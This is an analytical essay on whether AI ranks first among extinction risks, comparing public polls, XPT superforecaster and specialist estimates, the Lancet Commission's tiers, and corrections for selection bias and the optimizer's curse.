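The public often gives AI a high probability of causing extinction while ranking it low among threats. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The median was three times the AI researchers' 5% and higher than Ord's 10%. But in the poll from 2023, Americans ranked AI last of five threats. The two surveys had different respondents, but the contrast suggests that outsiders may rank AI low because they think other threats are worse, and not necessarily because they think the specialists' AI figures are too high.

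The survey that accompanied the XPT allows a more direct comparison because people gave percentages for both AI and nuclear war. The respondents were college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, and 478 of them answered the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about nuclear war. These are the public medians:

| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
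| Nuclear war causes extinction | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Nuclear war kills more than 10% of humanity | 4% | 6% | 10% |

Nuclear war led AI by a factor of a thousand for 2030, and the two tied for 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' estimates also put nuclear war ahead at first, but AI later caught up and then overtook it.

One reason for the tie is that the graduates thought a nuclear catastrophe would be very hard to survive. Dividing their 2% for extinction by their 10% for catastrophe suggests that about one in five such wars would kill everyone. The superforecasters' figures imply about one in 54. Applying their ratio to the graduates' 10% gives:

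10% ÷ 54 = about 0.19%

With nuclear war at 0.19% and AI still at 2%, AI would lead by a factor of more than ten. So the public's ranking depends heavily on what people believe about nuclear winter and the survival of remote communities, subjects few of them will have studied.

Reading much into an exact tie would be unwise anyway, because people asked for a percentage often choose a round number, and rounding between 1% and 2% could hide a twofold difference. The graduates' extinction estimates were also much lower in the "1 in X" format, where the median for AI was half the median for all causes. This is a weak hint that AI might rank ahead.

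### Has AI moved up?

When YouGov first asked Britons in 2016 to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction, 5% included robots or AI. The share was 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release and a widely reported warning by leading figures in AI about extinction. But more people still chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

News can change how people rank the other threats just as quickly. In January 2022, YouGov found nuclear war and climate change almost level in Britain, at 43% and 42%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, nuclear war jumped to 61% while climate change barely changed, at 41%. People had a reason to think nuclear war more likely, since a nuclear power was now at war. But the ranking had gone from two near-equal leaders to one in a few weeks.

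The American figures from 2025 show no further rise. The share choosing AI fell from 16% in August to 12% in September, a drop about as large as chance might produce with samples of this size. The September respondents had also just answered questions about God, the Bible and the Rapture, the belief that Christians will be taken up to heaven at the end of the world. Those questions may have made them think of other ways the world could end, although the share choosing a religious apocalypse only rose from 12% to 14%.

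By 2026 many more Americans were worried about AI, at least on the left. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Other polls that year gave very different totals, depending on the question:

- 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*
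- about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026)
- 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)

These headline figures cover only AI. Fear of nuclear war may also have risen in a year when the United States fought a war with Iran, so growing worry about AI doesn't show that AI has moved up the ranking.

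The worry may also be fairly shallow. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't name it. Someone who really believed that AI would probably kill everyone would surely rank it above taxes. Many of these voters may have meant only that extinction was conceivable, or that it was too far off to affect their vote.

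### Experts with broader interests

In 2025 the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts from universities, businesses, governments, international organisations and civil society about global risks. They ranked extreme weather first for the next ten years and adverse outcomes of AI fifth.

The Forum asked about severity over a decade, so AI's lower rank there doesn't show that respondents thought it less likely to cause extinction than the threats ranked above it. The Forum's report never mentions human extinction as a risk, and it discusses AI mostly in terms of lost jobs and military misuse. Someone could expect floods and heatwaves to do more damage than AI by 2035 and also think AI far more likely to cause extinction by 2100. Ord could have given the Forum's ranking without changing any estimate in his table.

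About 40% of the respondents saw global catastrophic risks looming over the next ten years from environmental causes, compared with 18% for geopolitical causes, which would include nuclear war, and 12% for technological ones. These percentages aren't comparable with the superforecasters' because the Forum did not use the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. The Forum's sample is also selected, by professional standing and by links to the institutions it deals with, and such people may worry most about the risks that already disrupt governments and businesses.

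Some expert reports list threats without ordering them by probability. Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) describes the Global Challenges Foundation's latest report, which covers five threats, including climate change, biodiversity loss and weapons of mass destruction. That report covers AI only as used in military decision-making, so it couldn't rank uncontrollable AI first. RAND's 2024 assessment, which has a thirty-year horizon, doesn't settle the question either.

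### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026 a commission of health experts seemed to provide a ranking that did concern extinction. The medical journal *The Lancet* set up the commission, and its chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs a health statistics institute in Seattle. It identified 17 major threats to health before 2100. According to *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026), it put only two in a top tier with "extinction potential": the malicious use of AI, and nuclear conflict followed by famine. Climate change and natural pandemics went into the tier below, with obesity and smoking. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they were so unlikely this century.

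*Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the commission's odds of extinction from AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, to the XPT. Because the health experts did not reach these odds independently, the commission is not strong support for AI's high position, and counting it as a second source would count the same forecasters twice.

The commission also worried about a different danger from AI than Ord did. Its top tier includes the use of AI to create biological weapons, whereas Ord's 10% is for AI that does not share human goals. A disease that a terrorist designed with AI's help could equally count as an engineered pandemic, which Ord lists separately. The commission's lower tier contains only naturally occurring pandemics, so AI's place in the top tier partly reflects where the commission drew the line between AI and pandemics.

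Some coverage went further and put AI above nuclear war. A 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* ("*The Lancet* warns that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity"), puts the health loss by 2100 at about 10.4 billion disability-adjusted life years for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. A disability-adjusted life year is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

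These figures don't measure the chance of extinction. If everyone alive died and lost an average of 40 healthy years, the total would be more than 320 billion life years, about 30 times the figure for AI. The nuclear figure corresponds to about 133 million deaths, less than 2% of humanity. Obesity ranks above both, with 23.1 billion avoidable life years, but that doesn't make it the most likely cause of human extinction. As 凤凰网 explains, the commission designed the measure to show where action could help, not to dramatise the worst outcome.

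### Extinction this century

Most of these groups were not asked the question Ord addresses in his table. YouGov's questions about particular causes had no time frame, and the World Economic Forum asked about the next ten years. The two public samples asked about a suitable time frame are the XPT's college graduates and the British respondents in 2024. The graduates ranked AI equally with nuclear war. The British respondents mentioned AI about as often as natural disasters and far less often than climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics.

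Neither group put AI first, and neither did any of the other outside groups when asked about extinction without a deadline. The Lancet Commission came closest among the experts, with AI in a top tier of two, but it took its odds for AI from the XPT. So the rankings that put AI first for extinction this century still come from people who work on these risks and from forecasters who spent months studying them.

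## How large would the distortion have to be to take AI out of first place?

AI loses first place if the differential inflation is greater than AI's estimate divided by the runner-up's. This ratio is the ranking's break-even factor.

| Ranking | AI | Runner-up | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference survey | 5% | Nanotechnology weapons, 5% | 1 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Engineered pandemics, 3.3% | 3 |
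| XPT specialists, each on their own threat, extinction by 2100 | 3% | Engineered pathogens, 1% | 3 |
| XPT superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Nuclear war, 0.074% | 5.1 |

In 2008 AI only tied for first with nanotechnology, so correcting for any distortion in its favour would put it second. Without nanotechnology, war is the runner-up at 4% and the break-even factor is 1.25, which is small enough to come from people rounding their answers.

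AI would lose its lead in Ord's ranking if he had overstated its risk threefold relative to that of engineered pandemics. That isn't an enormous error. Groups of AI researchers differed by three- to fourfold on the chance of catastrophe, and the simple model of self-selection produced a false lead for AI of almost sixfold over a rival threat. But a threefold difference between groups on AI would change AI's lead over pandemics by the same factor only if the groups agreed about pandemics, and nobody asked them about that.

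The distortion would have to be much larger for threats further down the list to overtake AI. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for either nuclear war or climate change, so a critic who thinks either belongs above AI needs to find a hundredfold distortion.

### AI against nuclear war

To estimate the actual distortion, we need a group to compare the specialists with. The XPT's superforecasters are the obvious choice, since they answered the same questions but hadn't built careers around any of the threats. On extinction by 2100, the AI experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters' median for AI, and the nuclear experts' median was 7.4 times the superforecasters' median for nuclear war:

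differential inflation = (3% ÷ 0.38%) ÷ (0.55% ÷ 0.074%) = 7.9 ÷ 7.4 = about 1.1

The specialists were far more worried than the superforecasters, by a similar factor for both threats. The specialists' figure for AI is 5.5 times their figure for nuclear war, and for the superforecasters the ratio is 5.1.

This near-perfect match holds only for extinction by 2100. The other medians from Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute allow the same calculation for earlier dates and for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. A ratio below 1 means nuclear war ranks first.

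| Outcome | AI ÷ nuclear war, superforecasters | AI ÷ nuclear war, specialists | Differential inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 3 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 17.5 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The differential inflation is highest for 2030 and falls for later dates. Much of this is probably because the AI experts expected advanced AI about 14 years earlier than the superforecasters did, which matters much more for a forecast that ends in 2030 than for one that ends in 2100.

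For catastrophe, the distortion is large enough to change the order. The specialists' estimate of AI risk by 2100 is 5.6 times the superforecasters', while their estimate of nuclear risk is only twice as high. The ratio between the two groups is therefore 2.8 times as large for AI as for nuclear war. Because the specialists rate an AI catastrophe only 1.5 times as likely as a nuclear one, using the superforecasters' estimates instead puts nuclear war first.

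The result depends on whether risks are ranked by extinction or by mass death, because nuclear experts and superforecasters disagree more about worse disasters. For 2030, the nuclear experts' median was 1.1 times the superforecasters' for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people, 2 times for a catastrophe, and 20 times for extinction. Only four nuclear experts answered the first question, but the pattern fits the Institute's suggestion that the two groups disagree more about nuclear winter than about war. The nuclear experts' pessimism about survival roughly offsets the AI experts' pessimism about AI in a ranking by extinction, but offsets less of it in a ranking by mass death.

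### What if AI specialists rate both threats?

These calculations use AI experts' views on AI and nuclear experts' views on nuclear war, but most rankings don't. Ord, for example, estimated every risk in his table himself, and a survey of AI safety researchers would get its nuclear estimate from people who work on AI.

The XPT offers a rough substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a separate nuclear estimate from experts whose speciality was some other threat. AI experts probably made up more than half of this group, because they outnumbered the biological and climate experts combined. Its median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear experts' 0.55%. Using it in place of their figure gives:

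AI's lead = 3% ÷ 0.19% = about 16

differential inflation = (3% ÷ 0.38%) ÷ (0.19% ÷ 0.074%) = about 3.1

By this calculation, AI's lead over nuclear war is three times as large when AI experts estimate both threats as when superforecasters do. This distortion would have to be five times as large to change the order. For catastrophe by 2100, these other experts gave nuclear war 8%, the same as the nuclear specialists did, so the differential inflation stays at 2.8 and nuclear war still ranks first.

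People who study existential risk in general put the chance of nuclear war causing extinction by 2100 at 0.7%, even higher than the nuclear specialists did. So at least among the XPT's experts, a general interest in existential risk doesn't seem to make people complacent about nuclear war.

### Engineered pathogens

Engineered pathogens rank second in Ord's table. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the biological risk experts' median for extinction from them by 2100 as 1% and the superforecasters' as 0.01%. The experts' estimate is therefore 100 times as high, compared with 7.9 times for AI, so the differential inflation (AI's ratio divided by the ratio for pathogens) is about 0.08. AI's lead over pathogens is 38-fold in the superforecasters' estimates and threefold in the specialists'. If selection produced the gaps between the two groups, it has reduced AI's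 lead.

That factor of 100 is uncertain, though, because it comes from a separate survey after the tournament that only seven biological risk experts answered, half as many as had answered the same questions beforehand. If such estimates typically vary by a factor of ten, the median of seven people could differ from the field's by a factor of about eight in either direction by chance alone.

The superforecasters' estimate fell by about a factor of ten between the two surveys, while the experts' rose slightly. Before the tournament, the gap between the two groups must have been nearer tenfold than a hundredfold, similar to the twelvefold gap on AI at that point, so the differential inflation would have been close to 1. Dropout doesn't explain the change, because Williams found the same pattern among those who answered both surveys.

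The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They expected fewer large bioweapon attacks than the superforecasters did, and their median forecast was zero attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050. Yet they thought extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with the particular ways a disaster could happen, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If the second explanation is right, some of the 1% they gave for pathogens is risk from AI.

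Selection probably affected this group as well. Eight of the 14 biological risk experts who joined the tournament were graduate students, and when asked about the sample, the Institute said it expected them to be more worried than, say, people at a global health security conference. The evidence therefore doesn't support a precise correction to AI's lead over pathogens, but there is reason to doubt that selection has inflated estimates of AI risk much more than estimates of engineered pandemic risk, because the existential risk community takes both very seriously.

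For catastrophe, the gap between biological experts and superforecasters was much smaller, at 3% against 0.8%. The inflation for AI is then 1.5 times that for pathogens. Since the specialists' estimate for AI is four times their estimate for pathogens, AI would still rank above pathogens after correcting for this.

### Superforecasters as the baseline

All these figures treat the superforecasters as if selection hadn't affected them. Correcting the specialists' ranking in this way replaces it with the superforecasters' ranking, so AI stays first whenever the superforecasters put it first. The college graduates in the XPT's public survey gave AI and nuclear war a 2% chance each of causing extinction by 2100. With these graduates as the baseline, the specialists' differential inflation is 5.5 instead of 1.1. That equals AI's lead in the specialists' ranking, so correcting for it leaves AI tied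 with nuclear war.

The case for using superforecasters as the baseline is stronger than the case for using the public, but not overwhelming, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT's experts have been about as accurate so far. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that some forecasters with especially strong recent records, including Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but also noted that this was a tiny sample with strong community ties.

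Superforecasters' estimates may have their own distortion. Nuclear war would be the more likely cause of extinction by 2100 only if they had overstated AI risk, relative to nuclear risk, by a factor of more than 5.1. They could equally have understated AI risk, for instance by underestimating how fast AI would improve. The published XPT figures also can't be used to estimate any overstatement of AI risk relative to climate risk.

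The choice of summary statistic matters less. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) pooled the answers of the XPT's superforecasters and experts and converted them into yearly risks. The median risk from AI is ten times that from nuclear war, and the mean is about six times as high. But at the 5th percentile, among the most optimistic answers that weren't exactly zero, the risk from nuclear war is about seven times that from AI.

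### The optimizer's curse

Even a group with no selection or bias can exaggerate the threat it ranks first. Suppose five threats each have a true probability of 0.1%, and an honest estimator is equally likely to put each one, independently, ten times too high or too low. The chance that at least one comes out at 1% is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, so the estimator will almost always give the top-ranked threat ten times its true probability.

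The optimizer's curse is that the top item in a list of noisy estimates probably got there partly because of an error in its favour. At auctions people call it the winner's curse, because the winner is often the bidder who overvalued the item most.

In June 2026 titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applied the idea to existential risk with a simulation:

1. Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law that starts at 1 in 10 million, so that for every tenfold rise in danger, threats become ten times rarer.
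2. Multiply each one by a random error, which is within a factor of 100 in either direction about two-thirds of the time. titotal based this on how widely experts disagree in surveys.
3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare the estimate with the truth.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

The top threat typically had an estimated probability of about 1 in 100 and a true probability of around 1 in a million. The median overestimate was about 60,000-fold, or about a thousandfold with ten threats instead of 100. titotal also tried an evaluator who underestimated every threat by a factor of 1,000 on average, and the top estimate was still about ten times too high.

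titotal contrasts this with GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. GiveWell cut one estimate of the benefits of deworming by a factor of about eight because it relied so heavily on a single trial. titotal looked for similar corrections among people who estimate existential risks and found none.

### Does the model fit AI?

The 60,000 figure depends heavily on the first two steps. A commenter, dan.pandori, objected that titotal had guaranteed the result by making the true risks too similar and the errors too large. In reply, titotal ran the model with smaller errors and more varied true risks, which spanned about seven powers of ten in one example run. The median overestimate fell but was still more than a hundredfold.

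Another commenter, Jack_S, objected, more seriously, that the model almost rules out highly dangerous threats from the start. The arithmetic supports this. Under the default power law, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability of 1% or more, so a list of 100 has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. If we start nearly certain that no threat is that dangerous, any estimate of 1% will look like a mistake. titotal concedes that the power law is the part of the argument most likely to be wrong, and there is no data on extinctions to check it against.

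Jack_S also thought the model ignored what people learn about a threat after they first rank it. He argued that several thinkers had identified the danger from AI independently, often before anyone ranked it, and that the evidence for it had since grown. titotal doubted that debate corrects such estimates well, citing how few people changed their minds in the XPT, and suspected that an early overestimate had spread through a close-knit community. The overlap between the published rankings makes that plausible for Ord's table. It is less plausible for the superforecasters, who put the risk from AI far lower than Ord did and ranked nuclear war above engineered pathogens.

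Even a huge overestimate need not change the order. A commenter called MaxReith pointed out that when all the estimates are equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate is still the most likely to be the most dangerous. Correcting for the overestimate lowers every estimate but keeps them in the same order.

The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. In another version of the simulation, titotal made half of the threats "grounded", with errors typically within a factor of ten, and left the other half "speculative", with errors typically within a factor of 100. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. titotal noted that Ord's hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war is smaller than 175, so someone who found AI risk much harder to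 estimate could accept Ord's figures and still think nuclear war was the bigger threat.

### Correcting for noisier AI estimates

The XPT's participants disagreed much more about AI than about nuclear war. In Grilo's data, the 95th percentile of the yearly estimates is 489,000 times the 5th percentile for AI and 5,760 times for nuclear war. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve, their standard deviations are about 1.7 powers of ten for AI and 1.1 for nuclear war.

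We can use these figures to see how far the curse might affect AI's lead. A standard correction pulls each estimate towards the level of a typical threat, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisier. With everything in base-ten logarithms:

corrected estimate = typical threat + w × (estimate − typical threat)

w = T² ÷ (T² + E²)

Here T is the standard deviation of the true risks of different threats, and E is the standard deviation of the errors. If T is 2, which is only a guess, w is 0.57 for AI and 0.75 for nuclear war. The next table gives AI's lead over nuclear war after the correction.

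| Assumed risk from a typical threat | Ord (100 before correction) | XPT superforecasters (5.1 before correction) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 in a million | 4 | 0.8 |

With Ord's estimates, AI stays ahead of nuclear war in every row, though by far less. The superforecasters' ranking is much less secure, and nuclear war comes first in the bottom row. AI would also stay ahead of engineered pandemics in Ord's table if the two estimates were equally noisy, but its lead would shrink from threefold to about 1.9-fold.

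The correction is probably too strong for the superforecasters, because it treats the disagreement between individuals as the error in the group's median, and some individual errors cancel out when many people answer. Errors that raise a person's estimates for both threats, such as those caused by general worry, also have little effect on the ratio. But a mistake that everyone shares doesn't create disagreement, so the correction would miss it.

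There is also no agreed figure for a typical threat. Jim Buhler, another commenter, argued that people comparing health charities know roughly what a typical one achieves and can distrust a result far above it. It is much less clear what to compare a new existential risk with. Whether to use 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million as the typical figure is a matter of opinion, and that choice is enough to decide whether AI or nuclear war comes first.

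### How to adjust a ranking

Agreement within one community should count roughly as one opinion. AI leads nuclear war by a factor of 100 in Ord's table, 5 in the 2008 survey, 5.1 among the superforecasters and 1 (a tie) among the college graduates. The geometric mean of all four is about 7. But Ord and the 2008 survey both come from the circle around the Future of Humanity Institute, so it is fairer to average those two first, which gives 22. Averaging that with the other two reduces AI's lead to about 4.9. If a reader thinks the graduates' guesses are worth little and leaves them out, the lead is about 11.

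Both numbers in a comparison should come from the same people, because mixing groups can reverse the ranking. Dividing the XPT's AI experts' 3% for AI by the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear war makes AI look 41 times as likely to cause extinction by 2100. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI by the nuclear experts' 0.55% puts nuclear war first. Comparing ratios within a group avoids this problem and cancels out any pessimism that raises both estimates by the same factor, but a group that worries about AI in particular will still give AI too large a lead. In the XPT, that extra worry roughly tripled AI's lead over nuclear war for outcomes by 2100, when AI experts' figures for AI are set beside other experts' figures for nuclear war. A twofold or threefold lead among people who work on AI is therefore weak evidence about which threat should rank first, while a hundredfold lead is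 hard to explain by selection alone.

Finally, a ranking needs an outcome and a date. Without them, a claim like "AI is the greatest threat" is too vague to check or compare with others. In October 2022, superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by 2100. But the same people put nuclear war first for extinction by 2030, and for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100.
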